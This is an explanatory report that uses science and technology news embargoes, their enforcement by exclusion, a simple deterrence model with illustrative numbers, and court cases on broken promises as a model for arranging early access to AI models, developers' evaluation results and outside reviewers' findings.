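# News embargoes as a model for early access to AI evaluation results

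## What is a news embargo, and what would be embargoed in AI?

Under a news embargo, a source shares information early on condition that nobody who receives it publishes before a set time. Scientific journals use embargoes for new papers, governments for budgets and economic statistics, and companies for products. Developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also give some outsiders early access. They let them test a model, or read the developer's own test results, before the public sees either, and the two sides have to agree on what may be made public and when. News embargoes have long been used to settle similar questions, with both successes and failures. The obvious difficulty in using them for AI is that developers are commercial rivals, and what a tester learns about one company's model may be worth money to another.

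### How the bargain works

EurekAlert! (2018), the press-release service of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, defines an embargo as the date and time when reporters may publish information they received early in exchange for agreeing to wait. The embargo period runs from when reporters receive the material until it can be made public.

Springer Nature's *Information for press and public information officers* sets out the embargo process for the Nature journals, which is typical. The publisher sets a publication time. About a week before, it sends a press release to registered journalists and gives them access to the full papers on a password-protected site, along with the authors' contact details. The journalists read the papers, interview the authors and look for independent scientists who can judge the findings. The papers and the news stories come out together at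 the set time. The usual penalty for breaking an embargo is losing early access, temporarily or permanently, and Springer Nature has removed journalists from its list for this. The journalist Jon Cartwright, in *Mind the hack*, describes the system as a "gentleman's agreement" with no legal obligation behind it.

Lead times vary. EurekAlert! accepts material up to two weeks ahead, the *Science* journals allow four days, and most reporters who answered a 2017 EurekAlert! survey thought five days was best.

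According to Cutts (2026), in *What is research journal embargo?*, the people who see an embargoed paper early are usually the journalist, the journalist's editor and an outside expert whom the journalist asks for comment. The journalist has to make sure the expert understands that the paper is confidential. The promise of confidentiality therefore extends to someone who may never have dealt with the journal.

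A separate rule limits when authors can talk to the press. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, barred scientists with papers awaiting publication from discussing the work with journalists. *Nature* and *Science* use milder versions. Cartwright reports that their authors may speak to the press once the advance press release is out, and may talk to other scientists, give conference talks and post preprints (public drafts) at any time. Without such a rule, a reporter who had heard about a finding elsewhere and had not agreed to the embargo could telephone the authors and ask about it.

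People sometimes use the word "embargo" loosely for two stricter arrangements, so the differences are worth fixing here:

- An embargo is a promise about timing, which the source enforces mainly by threatening to withhold future access.
- A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a signed contract that forbids disclosure, with or without an end date, and that a court can enforce.
- A lockup is a controlled room or system in which people read information early but cannot send it out before release.

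The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Media Advisory* (2026) scheduled a lockup for its 2026 budget from 9 a.m. to 2 p.m., when the finance minister would begin speaking. At the US Department of Labor's lockup, reporters got employment and inflation figures 30 minutes before their release, in a monitored room with equipment to detect signals, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Questions and Answers about Eliminating Electronics from DOL Lock-up Facility*. The department permanently closed that lockup in June 2020.

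### Origins and purposes

The press asked for embargoes first. Cartwright traces them to the 1920s, when newspapers and news agencies got their first specialist science editors, who demanded advance copies of papers so that they had time to understand difficult ideas. Publishers gave way, and by the 1950s most elite journals were sending out papers under embargo. Vincent Kiernan, in an essay for the American Physical Society (APS), agrees that the press asked first but dates the beginnings to the 1930s and 1940s. He adds that researchers and officials came to like the idea once they saw the advantages of controlling the flow of news.

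Journals now give two reasons for embargoes. One is accuracy, because reporters who have several days can read the whole paper and find someone to criticise it. The other is equal treatment. PLOS's *Embargo Policy*, for example, promises journalists "fair and equal opportunity" to research a story. Equal treatment also supports accuracy, because when no one can publish until the embargo lifts, reporters can't beat their competitors by skipping a phone call.

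Both reasons have critics. Kiernan points out that reporters cover Supreme Court decisions, tax bills and air crashes without an embargo, though these can be just as technical, and that a reporter with a week's notice may not spend much of the week on the story. This is an argument by analogy, and neither Kiernan's essay nor the journals' policies compare error counts in stories written with and without an embargo, so they leave open how much embargoes improve accuracy. Equal treatment is easier to confirm, since everyone on the list gets the same paper at the same time, but reporters need credentials to get on the list. Some journalists don't want equal treatment, either. David Whitehouse, a former science editor at the BBC's news website, told Cartwright that reporters are competitive by nature and want to get their story out first.

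Publicity is another motive, though formal policies mention it less. Parthasarathy (2006) acknowledged in *Science in the News*, a *PLoS Biology* editorial, that embargoes amount to free marketing for journals, because every outlet runs the story on the same day. The journal's own paper on the songs of male mice had drawn more than 40,000 downloads in one week after wide press coverage. A commentary in *Physics Today* goes further and argues that embargoes mainly benefit journals, not reporters. Journals enforce embargoes partly because they benefit from coordinated coverage, whereas an AI developer may or may not want such coverage of what a tester has found.

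### Evaluations and outside reviewers

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes several methods. Automated tests put questions or tasks to a model and grade the replies, often with a second model that follows an expert's marking guide. Agent tests give the model tools and a longer job, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

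OpenAI sorts the claims that such tests can support into three groups: whether a model can do something, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it compares with other models under equivalent conditions.

Developers run many evaluations themselves. An outside reviewer is a person or organisation independent of the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's evidence. The main reason to have one is that a company's claims about its own product need a second opinion. Independence depends partly on money and ownership. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies neither own nor govern the reviewing organisation, that it have no other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on what it finds.

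Apollo Research, itself an outside reviewer, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside reviewers often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. During 2026, a few reviewers also began to work inside the companies, with access to staff and internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on November 16, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz objects that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

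Five days may be enough for a science reporter, who starts from a finished result, but a reviewer who receives a model needs longer because they have to produce the result. The AI Security Institute allows one to two weeks for its lightest round of tests, including quality checks and reporting, and several weeks for its most thorough.

### Three things that can be shared early

"Early access" in AI can mean seeing the model, the developer's own results, or the reviewer's findings early. These differ in who has the information first and what harm a leak would do.

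An AI embargo could cover the model itself, which reviewers would use before release. This most resembles the embargo on product reviews, in which makers of video games, films and computer hardware give critics the product early and the critics hold their reviews until an agreed date. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades this kind of access by depth. Black-box access lets a reviewer send the model queries and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access opens the whole system, including the ability to train it further. A leak could reveal that the model exists and what it can do, and with deeper access it could also reveal how the developer built it.

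**The developer's own results.** The same paper distinguishes information about a model from access to it. Information includes the developer's internal evaluation results, along with details of training data and safety measures. These results are the closest match to an embargoed journal paper, because someone else has done the work and written it up, and the early reader's job is to understand and question it. Reviewers can use such information to find tests that the developer missed and to check whether the developer's safety claims hold. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also warn that competitors could steal the design and training choices it reveals.

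When the reviewer's findings are embargoed, the reviewer becomes the source, and the developer reads the report before the public does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends this order for reviewers who work inside a company. The developer would have a narrow right to black out sensitive information, but the reviewer would keep editorial control, so the company could not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The reviewer would also state whether any cuts affect the conclusions. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), however, Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what reviewers may publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

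In this last case, it helps to distinguish an embargo, which determines when a report may appear, from a right to redact, which determines what it may contain. A contract can include either one without the other, so a reviewer could accept a two-week wait but refuse every cut, or accept cuts but refuse to wait.

### Who plays which part

Nobody appears to have proposed a standing scheme for AI evaluations called an "embargo", so this report draws a comparison rather than describing an existing system. The recommendation that developers read a reviewer's report before publication comes close to such a scheme. So does *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes fuller reporting of AI evaluations, including a timeline from test to release that shows which audiences received the results at each stage. The timeline would record who had early access, but would not by itself require anyone to wait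 before publishing.

The parts line up as follows. "Host" means the body that sets the release time, decides who gets early access and imposes penalties.

| Part | Science news | Developer shares a model or its results | Reviewer shares findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Journal and authors | Developer | Outside reviewer |
| Early reader | Journalist | Outside reviewer | Developer |
| Host | Journal | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract |
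| Commercial rival of the source or subject | No clear counterpart | Rival developer | Rival developer |
| Last to know | Public | Public | Public |

An AI developer that sets an embargo is often also the subject of the news, whereas news embargoes keep these roles somewhat separate. A journal that sets an embargo has an interest in coverage, but the research is someone else's. The developer can deny future early access to a reader whose job is to criticise its product.

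The rival developer is harder to match to anyone in a news embargo. Newspapers are rivals too, but every newspaper on a journal's list has the same paper and has made the same promise. They compete to publish, so if one breaks the embargo, the others can see it. Competing scientists are a slightly better match, because the expert whom a journalist asks for comment may well be working on the same problem as the authors. By that stage, though, the journal has accepted the paper, and the authors probably have little to lose if a competitor reads it five days early.

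A rival developer has made no promise to anyone, sells to the same customers, and could act on news of an unreleased model without publishing anything. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that reviewers who work for several AI companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, from one to another. A rival is more directly involved in a comparative evaluation, where its own model may be one of those tested. And if several developers agree to hold their results until the same hour, each is a source with its own reason to publish first, whereas a journal wants the whole press to publish together.

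## What makes journalists keep an embargo, and when do they break it?

A journalist who receives an embargoed story could publish it at once and beat every competitor. Publishing before the set time, whether deliberately or by accident, is called an embargo break. Most journalists wait, even though the law rarely compels them to. The simplest explanation is that they expect to need the same source again and fear exclusion, the loss of early access. Game theorists call this a repeated game because the same parties face the same choice many times, and each can respond to what the other did before.

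### What a ban costs

Let g be the one-time gain from publishing early, such as extra readers and the credit for a scoop. Let a be the value of early access per week, and n the length of the ban in weeks. Finally, let d be a weekly discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later weeks count for less, because people are impatient and because a reporter may change jobs before the ban ends. A ban that starts the week after the break costs the journalist

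a(d + d² + … + dⁿ)

The source may miss the break, or may notice it and do nothing. If q is the chance that the source both catches and punishes the journalist, then someone who cares only about these gains and losses keeps the embargo when

g ≤ q × a(d + d² + … + dⁿ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 1, d = 0.99 and g = 10. Setting a = 1 means everything is measured in weeks of access, so publishing early is worth ten weeks of access.

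| Length of ban | Cost of the ban | Chance of punishment (q) needed to deter the break |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2.0 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 6 weeks | 5.8 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 26 weeks | 22.8 | 0.44 |
| 52 weeks | 40.3 | 0.25 |
| Permanent | 99 | 0.10 |

If punishment is certain, the shortest ban that deters this break is 11 weeks. Even a permanent ban is equivalent to losing only 99 weeks of access, because the journalist gives almost no weight to distant weeks. So no ban can deter a journalist whose story is worth more than that.

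q combines the chance that the source detects the break with the chance that it then punishes it. Detection is nearly certain in news, because breaking an embargo means publishing the story, so q depends mainly on whether the source punishes the break.

The condition above is too cynical because it gives no weight to the promise itself. Ivan Oransky, a journalist who writes the blog Embargo Watch, hates embargoes but honours them, because he thinks a reporter who dislikes an agreement shouldn't enter it. Colleagues' opinions matter too. *Who Broke the Embargo?* (Leifert, 2002) describes how, several times a year, reporters on the website of the National Association of Science Writers would angrily demand to know who had broken an embargo and what the punishment would be. A fuller version of the condition would add a term to the right-hand side for conscience and standing among peers. That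 term is probably large for many science reporters, which would explain why even weak penalties often seem to be enough.

### Short bans and long ones

In November 2007 the *New York Times* reported that measles deaths in Africa had fallen by 91%, from 396,000 in 2000 to 36,000 in 2006. The figures were under a World Health Organization (WHO) embargo, according to Adweek's *Don't Mess With The WHO's Press Office*. The WHO dropped the newspaper from its media distribution list for two weeks and asked its communications staff not to brief *Times* reporters on stories it planned to send through that list. Oransky, in *Embargoes, the NY Times, and the WHO*, thought the punishment was probably appropriate but not very severe, since two weeks is short and the *Times* could report on the WHO without embargoed material. Oransky was surprised that the WHO had emailed other journalists about it, whereas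 journals' notices about broken embargoes often didn't even name the offender.

About a week later, the WHO had to lift an embargo on a story about children's medicines because someone had again published early. Oransky (2007), in *WHO media sanctions have little effect*, found two culprits, *Matangi Tonga* and Voice of America, going by the time stamps on their stories.

This matches the model's prediction for a two-week ban, but the evidence is weak. Nobody established whether the two outlets broke the embargo on purpose, and a longer ban might not have stopped them either. Still, announcing the ban may have worked against the WHO. Public shaming adds to the punishment, but announcing a mild penalty also shows every other outlet how little it would lose by breaking an embargo.

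Medical conferences threaten much harsher penalties. The European Society of Cardiology enforced its rules at its 2012 congress by telling reporters from Medscape Medical News to hand in their badges and leave. Its statement (European Society of Cardiology, 2012) lists the other penalties: a year off the press list for the reporter, no access to the next year's congress, and the same bar on the reporter's outlet. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC.26 Media & Communications Policies* (2025) allow it to withdraw embargo access for one year from a journalist or a whole news organisation, and to punish a researcher or company whose early briefing led to the break.

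A year's ban from an annual meeting doesn't quite fit the model, because access to a conference doesn't arrive in equal weekly amounts. The reporter loses one event, about a year away. If the meeting is worth A, then at d = 0.99 losing it is equivalent to losing about 0.6A today. The meeting could be a large part of the year's work for a specialist cardiology site, while a general news agency would probably miss it less.

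Editors have a reason to stop a reporter from breaking an embargo when the penalty bars the employer as well as the reporter. The reporter may gain personally from a scoop, but every colleague who covers the same field would also lose early access.

### Accidents

In March 2019 Reuters published the results of two trials of heart-valve replacement a day before researchers were due to present them at the American College of Cardiology's annual meeting and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) was to publish them. Reuters said that it had released the information inadvertently and had reviewed its internal processes. The college and the journal made opposite decisions about the mistake.

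TCTMD's *My Takeaways From ACC 2019* (2019), by the editor of the cardiology news site, reports how NEJM and the American College of Cardiology responded when Reuters broke an embargo. NEJM imposed no penalty. Its spokesperson said the break was unintentional, Reuters had been the first to contact the journal about it, and cutting off access would silence coverage without doing any good. The College barred Reuters staff from registering as on-site media for the 2020 meeting and from seeing embargoed material beforehand.

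Each decision has some merit. The threat of a ban can make an outlet more careful, even though nobody decides to break an embargo by accident. Suppose that better checks would cut the yearly chance of an accidental break from 5% to 1%, and that every break brings a one-year ban that takes away 40 weeks of access. The checks are then worth up to 1.6 weeks of access a year (0.04 × 40). If sources forgave every accident, the checks would save no access, and outlets that broke embargoes deliberately would have a reason to claim that theirs were accidents. But if a source never forgives, outlets have no reason to admit a break quickly, and a quick warning helps the source limit the damage.

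The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science* and runs EurekAlert!, has taken a middle course, considering the offender's record when it sets a penalty. In July 2016 Philipp Hummel, an editor at *Die Welt*, accidentally published a piece about unpublished research. Hummel had used EurekAlert! for six years without breaking an embargo, and he told Vence, in *Q&A*, that AAAS had therefore given him 90 days of probation instead of blocking his access. The next month the website Motherboard ran a story about how dogs understand human speech before the embargo lifted, then pulled it and apologised. Motherboard and its parent company, Vice, lost access to embargoed EurekAlert! material for six weeks. According to the National Association of Science Writers' *Embargo break and its consequences* (2016), AAAS appreciated the apology but found that Motherboard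 reporters had been involved in an earlier violation.

In the model, probation doesn't hurt a reporter who keeps later embargoes, but it raises the likely penalty for another break. This makes sense if most first breaks are accidents, because a careful outlet will rarely have a second one, while an outlet that breaks embargoes on purpose will soon run out of chances.

Penalties can also hit people who had no control over the mistake. The organisers of the 2012 European congress ejected TCTMD's editor, Shelley Wood, and a theheart.org colleague, and banned them for a year because an affiliated publication had scheduled a story to go live a few hours too soon. They relaxed the ban after the pair petitioned and explained that the other publication was responsible.

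Some accidental breaks are bound to happen when so many people have early access. Cartwright reports that *Science* emailed about 5,400 journalists every week, or roughly 280,000 emails a year. Even if only one in 100,000 led to a break, there would be nearly three breaks a year, so a few can happen even when almost everyone keeps their promise. Martin Leon, a lead investigator on one of the 2019 heart-valve trials, told TCTMD that breaches had become inevitable because so many groups now see new data before its release. Jeffrey Popma, who helped lead the other trial, would prefer journals to give the media no early copies.

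### Leaks from people who promised nothing

The threat of exclusion works only on people who have access to lose. In the model, someone who never joined the arrangement has a = 0, so a ban of any length has no effect on them.

The Mars water story of June 2000 is the clearest case. *Science* was due to publish a paper on June 30 about images suggesting that there was, or had recently been, liquid water on Mars. On June 19 NASA Watch, an independent website, reported that NASA had briefed the White House on a major discovery involving water on the planet. Other sites added details the next day, and by June 21 the story led *USA Today*'s front page. NASA moved its press conference forward to June 22, and *Science* released the paper an hour before it.

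Cartwright says that *Science* and NASA saw this as an embargo break. But *That Time NASAWatch Scooped The Water On Mars Story* (Cowing, 2020) quotes *Science*'s own account from the time, which traced the information to anonymous NASA headquarters staff and researchers around the country. No reporter appeared to have seen the paper, so the journalists had not broken a promise.

The early stories also contained mistakes, and NASA called some of the stories "incorrect in significant areas". David Whitehouse, then at the BBC, wrote that brackish water appeared to be seeping from beneath the surface. But the images showed only traces of past springs, which could have been two million years old. Defenders of embargoes could cite this error as an example of what happens without one. Cartwright thinks the Ingelfinger rule was more to blame, because it kept reporters from checking the story with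 the paper's authors.

Several other leaks began outside the press. In 1989 the chemist Martin Fleischmann unwittingly gave a *Financial Times* reporter details of a cold fusion claim, and the newspaper ran the story a day before the University of Utah's press conference. In 1996 news of possible signs of life in a Martian meteorite leaked through the White House, which NASA had briefed, as Faye Flam recalls in a Valley News column. Companies and peer reviewers leak too. When a reviewer's comments about a heart trial reached the *Wall Street Journal*, NEJM punished the reviewer but not the newspaper, because it was "just reporting what it heard", according to The Scientist's *NEJM punishes reviewer for breaking embargo*.

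Not every host has been so restrained. Embargo Watch's *We asked them to honor our embargo, but they chose not to* recalls that in 2002 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* blacklisted the reporter Pat Anstett for a story about a major study it was about to publish, although Anstett had relied on independent reporting, not embargoed material. The reporter had promised only to hold material that the journal supplied, but the journal used its control over access to punish reporting that the promise didn't cover. Exclusion requires no court or agreed procedure, so little besides bad publicity prevents a host from using it this way.

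A hacker even further outside the arrangement broke into EurekAlert! on September 9, 2016. Two days later the hacker sent Hummel, who was still on probation, a message offering access to embargoed releases, and Hummel reported it to AAAS. The hacker then posted two embargoed press releases on Twitter, and AAAS took the whole site offline, according to BuzzFeed News' *Hackers Take Over Major Science Journalism Site*. The hacker had also obtained users' names and passwords. The service had about 12,000 accredited journalists at the time, and the disruption lasted almost two weeks.

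The hacker seems to have assumed that a journalist in trouble over an embargo would want revenge or a way back in. But Hummel still had access and risked losing it by accepting the offer, so Hummel had an incentive to report it, whatever other reasons there were. The threat of exclusion could not deter the hacker, who expressed indifference to journalists' arguments about embargoes, according to Science|Business' *Leading science news service compromised by cyberattack* (2016). Passwords and access controls have to stop such people, and when those fail, all the embargoed material in a central store is exposed at once.

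### Lifting the embargo for everyone

When a story comes out early, whoever set the embargo usually lifts it for all journalists. Embargo Watch records many examples. *Science* immediately lifted its embargo on a study of Arctic dogs after a violation and apologised to reporters. The *Journal of Experimental Biology* also lifted an embargo when the *Guardian* published a story on mantis shrimp larvae early. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* did so twice, once after a UK news agency published early and once because the lead researcher's institute had posted a press release days early.

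Lifting an embargo once someone has broken it is partly a matter of fairness, since it would be strange to hold the honest reporters to a promise that no longer protects anything. It also reduces the gain from breaking an embargo. In 2019 TCTMD had its own story online within an hour of the lift, so Reuters had a much shorter lead than the full day it would otherwise have had. In the illustrative example, if a fast lift cuts the gain g from 10 to 4, a six-week ban, which was too short before, now deters the break when the chance of punishment is above about 0.7.

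Journalists who keep an embargo plan to publish at the set time, so when someone else breaks it, they have to either rush out what they have or publish late. After Motherboard broke the embargo on the dog study, Robert Lee Hotz of the *Wall Street Journal* complained to AAAS that all the coverage so far had been reduced to superficial rewrites of the press release. Flam doubts that the rush was necessary, since the study didn't concern an urgent threat, and argues that without an embargo, editors might not have treated it as breaking news at all. If Flam is right, embargoes create part of the temptation to break them, because a shared deadline makes a story look urgent and therefore worth publishing early.

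The 2019 break also provided some weak evidence on whether embargoes improve reporting. TCTMD asked Leon, who had given interviews before and after the embargo was lifted, whether they had differed in quality, and Leon said "Absolutely not". But this is one investigator's impression, and many reporters had already prepared under the embargo.

### Will the source carry out the threat?

Exclusion also hurts the source, which loses coverage. Whitehouse told Cartwright that a reporter would not normally break an embargo after agreeing to it, but would for a "humdinger of a story", and would then tell *Nature* that cutting off the BBC "will hurt you more than it'll hurt us".

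This affects both sides of the condition. A humdinger has a large g. A powerful outlet also has a low q, because the journal may decide that punishing it would do the journal too much harm. NEJM gave the loss of coverage as a reason for its leniency towards Reuters, so the worry is realistic. One case can't show whether NEJM would have been as forgiving towards a small website, or towards a deliberate break by Reuters.

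The source, however, also has future embargoes to protect. If *Nature* banned the BBC, it would lose coverage now, but if it let the BBC off, every other newsroom would learn that important outlets may publish when they like. A journal that deals with thousands of reporters has a strong reason to accept the immediate loss, while a company with a single product to launch has much less reason, because it gains little from deterring future breaches.

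Journalists sometimes break an embargo because the story matters more to them than keeping their access. In 1945 Edward Kennedy of the Associated Press (AP) broke an embargo on the news of Germany's surrender, which the Allies were holding back for political reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *AP fired reporter who broke news of WWII's end; now it apologizes* recounts that the agency publicly rebuked Kennedy and later fired him. It apologised 67 years later, when its president said that "the world needed to know". The case also shows that an employer can impose a heavier penalty than the loss of a source, though this did not stop Kennedy from reporting the surrender.

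### Where embargoes hold and where they fray

In technology journalism, by contrast, embargoes broke down within a few years. In December 2008 Michael Arrington, the founder of the news site TechCrunch, announced that the site would stop honouring most of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *TechCrunch no longer honoring news embargoes* (2008), Arrington said that breaks had been "rare, once-a-month things" a year earlier, but that nearly every embargo was now broken, by anything from a few minutes to half a day. Whoever published first got a huge boost, and public relations firms did little about the breaks. TechCrunch would still honour embargoes from trusted companies that gave it the news exclusively.

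Wade Roush, a technology journalist, put the rate much lower, at 10 to 25% by his own count, in Xconomy's *The News Embargo Is Dead. TechCrunch Killed It. Let's Move On* (2011). Both figures are rough, and Arrington was defending a decision to stop cooperating. But Roush and Arrington agree that offenders usually escaped punishment. Roush complained that companies whose embargoes TechCrunch had broken would find some excuse for the breach and bring it their next confidential story.

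Arrington named two exceptions, Microsoft and Google, which in some cases banned news organisations for a year. This gives some support to long bans, since the same reporters faced different penalties in the same period, but Microsoft and Google also produced more important news than a typical start-up, so a ban of any length would have hurt reporters more. Adweek's *Hey TechCrunch, Enough With the Embargoes Already* reports that the exceptions ended the following year, when Arrington declared that those two companies could no longer hold embargoes.

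Such a system can collapse quickly, partly because early information is useful to an honest reporter only if everyone else keeps the embargo too. Suppose that frequent breaks reduce the value of access from 1 to 0.2 a week. A reporter banned for a year then loses about 8 instead of 40, so even a certain ban no longer deters a break worth 10. Waiting also becomes less attractive, because someone else will probably publish first. Each break therefore makes the next one more likely. Roush responded by leaving the system altogether and told companies not to get in touch until their news was public, explaining in Xconomy that there was no point doing a lot of work before an embargo only for someone else to break it at the last minute.

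Reporters have had more reason to keep science embargoes than those set by start-ups. The leading journals publish every week, and a reporter on the science beat can expect to deal with them for years. A start-up may have only one announcement that anyone cares about, so a reporter loses nothing by being dropped from its list afterwards.

Science reporters also value access to the main journals far more than most single stories. When the publisher of NEJM planned a credential rule that would have put some publications at a disadvantage, the AHCJ, an association of health journalists, protested until the publisher gave way, which suggests that reporters depend on early copies. A ban from *Science* or NEJM is therefore a serious threat to a specialist, though less so to an outlet as large as the BBC.

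Finally, sources in either field can see who broke an embargo, because the early story carries the outlet's name and usually a time stamp. Being able to identify the outlet was not enough to protect technology companies' embargoes, but without it even the most valuable source would not have known whom to ban, and the length of the ban would not have mattered.

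## When can a broken embargo be taken to court?

A journalist who breaks an ordinary embargo can usually expect to lose early access rather than be sued. *Journals and the Media*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), describes embargoes as an "honor system" with no formal enforcement.

A contract normally needs an offer, an acceptance, something of value from each side, and an intention by both parties to be legally bound. Embargoes often meet the first three conditions, since a source offers early access and a journalist agrees to wait in return. But the two sides rarely think of this as a contract that either could enforce in court.

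If a company emails an unsolicited press release marked "embargoed until Tuesday" to 500 reporters, it has at most made them an offer. A reporter who never accepted it has no promise to break. Talking Biz News describes a dispute of this kind between the drug company Bayer and a reporter named Leuty, who objected that "you can't just say something is embargoed" because an embargo is an agreement. A journal can avoid the problem by having journalists accept its rules when they register, before they see any papers.

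### A promise can bind without a contract

An embargo may be binding even without a signed NDA. The leading US case on promises by journalists, *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, arose from an unwritten promise.

On October 27, 1982, shortly before Minnesota's election for governor, a Republican campaigner named Dan Cohen offered documents about a candidate to reporters from the *St. Paul Pioneer Press Dispatch* and the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* if they would keep his name out of the story. Both reporters promised. The documents were court records about Marlene Johnson, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor. They showed dropped charges of unlawful assembly from 1969 and a 1970 conviction, later vacated, for stealing $6 worth of sewing materials.

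Editors at the two newspapers separately overruled their reporters and named Cohen. They argued that his part in the story was itself news, and that a vaguer description would cast suspicion on other people. Cohen's employer fired him the day the stories appeared.

Cohen sued for breach of contract and misrepresentation. A jury awarded him $200,000 in compensation, plus $250,000 in punitive damages from each newspaper. An appeals court removed the punitive damages because Cohen hadn't proved fraud, and in 1990 the Minnesota Supreme Court overturned the compensation too. Justice Simonett wrote for the court that a reporter and a source don't ordinarily believe they are making a legally binding contract. He described an "I'll-scratch-your-back-if-you'll-scratch-mine" arrangement, in which each relies on the other's good faith. Most news embargoes could fairly be described the same way.

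The court then considered promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can make someone liable for a promise even without a contract. It applies if the person making the promise should expect someone else to act on it, the other person does so, and only enforcement can prevent an injustice. Neither side had raised this theory at trial; a justice brought it up during oral argument. The court concluded that it couldn't decide whether there was an injustice without examining why the editors had named Cohen, and that the First Amendment's protection of the press ruled out that inquiry.

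The US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice White (1991) wrote for the majority in *Dan Cohen v. Cowles Media Company* that the press must obey laws that apply to everyone, even if those laws incidentally make reporting harder. He reasoned that the newspapers had restricted themselves by making a promise, and Minnesota was only requiring people who make promises to keep them. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that the state would be penalising true statements about a political campaign, which it could do only to protect an interest "of the highest order".

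The majority left the Minnesota courts to decide whether Cohen met the test for promissory estoppel. Simonett (1992), in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co*, found that he did. The reporters had made a clear promise, and Cohen had relied on it and lost his job. Much of the evidence on injustice came from the newspapers' own staff. The reporters testified that the editors should have honoured the promise, and the editors admitted that they had never broken such a promise before or since. The court upheld the $200,000 award.

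### Would this work for an embargo?

A source could probably satisfy the first two parts of the test, because a journalist who accepts an embargo makes a clear promise about timing, and the source hands over the material because of it. The last part is harder to satisfy. Cohen lost his job, but a journal whose paper appears in the news a day early mainly loses some coordinated publicity, and a court might see no injustice that needs a remedy. The journalist's reason for breaking the embargo could also matter. The Minnesota court noted that the newspapers had shown no "compelling need" to break their word, but a journalist who published early to warn people about a dangerous product might be able to show one.

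After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cohen*, the legal journalist Denniston warned in *A Source May Hit You With Estoppel* that the press would find it much easier to lose a promissory estoppel case than a libel or privacy case. Few such losses followed in the next decade. In *Media Liability for Breach of Promise to Maintain a Source's Confidentiality*, Finnerty and Wanemaker (2004) counted more than 100 cases that cited *Cohen*, but fewer than half a dozen were about broken promises by the press.

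The results depended on the facts and on the state. A New York court made a newspaper contribute to damages after it published a recognisable photograph of an AIDS patient to whom it had promised anonymity. A federal court in Ohio rejected a source's claim because public policy favoured giving evidence to criminal investigators. Another claim failed partly because it fell under Virginia law, which doesn't recognise promissory estoppel. Awards tended to be small. In a separate Ohio case, a judge found that a *Business Week* reporter had committed fraud and breached a contract, but awarded only $7,500 to a company that had sought $45 million in punitive damages, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court denies punitive damages in fraud claim against Business Week* (1999).

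Finnerty and Wanemaker describe five later decisions on confidentiality, all of which concern a source's identity, not the timing of a story. *Cohen* therefore removes a constitutional defence that a journalist might have used in an embargo case, but a source would still have to persuade a state court that an early story caused an injustice.

### Embargoes that courts impose

English judges do punish breaches of one kind of embargo, the one on their own draft judgments. Courts send these drafts to the parties' lawyers in confidence, mainly so that they can correct errors and prepare for publication. In December 2020 Timothy Crosland, who was representing a climate charity, emailed the result of a case about Heathrow airport to the Press Association the day before its release. Crosland called this civil disobedience. The UK Supreme Court's *Her Majesty's Attorney General (Applicant) v Crosland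 (Respondent)* (2021) records a £5,000 fine for criminal contempt of court.

The penalty was for breaking a court order, so a journal or an AI developer couldn't obtain it just by using the word "embargo". The court distinguished its order from duties of confidence that can arise under a contract or in equity, the branch of English law that can impose obligations without a contract. A journalist or reviewer who accepts confidential material in England might therefore owe such a duty without signing anything. It is less certain that a court would enforce that duty over an ordinary press embargo, particularly when the source intends to publish everything a few days later.

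In 2025 a media manager at the law firm Fieldfisher confused the two kinds of embargo. She sent a confidential draft judgment to four journalists and told them not to report it before the release time, as she would with a press release. In *Glaister & Anor v Assistant Coroner for North Wales*, Mr Justice Fordham (2025) found that showing the draft to any journalist was a breach, even though there was no evidence that any of them had published early. The court learned of the breach because a BBC journalist mentioned having a copy when asking another party for comment, and the judge was confident that it would never have found out otherwise.

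### What a signature adds

A signed NDA largely settles whether the parties meant to be legally bound. It can also define which information is confidential, for how long, and who else may see it. It can forbid using the information privately, such as by passing a rival's test results to a product team, which a simple promise not to publish would allow. (Trading shares on the information may separately break securities law.) The parties can also agree in advance on a sum for any breach, known as liquidated damages, which is useful for an embargo because the harm from early publication is hard to price. White remarked that if Cohen's agreement had contained such a clause, the payment would clearly have been a cost of acquiring news and not a punishment by the state.

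A source that learns of a planned breach in time can also ask for an injunction, a court order that forbids publication. Law Gazette reports that an English judge granted one against Bloomberg, along with £25,000 in damages, to protect the identity of a businessman under investigation. That claim was based on privacy, however, not on a broken promise.

The effect on incentives is easy to add to the earlier model. Let D be the damages, measured in weeks of access, and r the chance that the source sues and wins. The journalist now keeps the embargo when

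g ≤ q × (value of the access lost) + r × D

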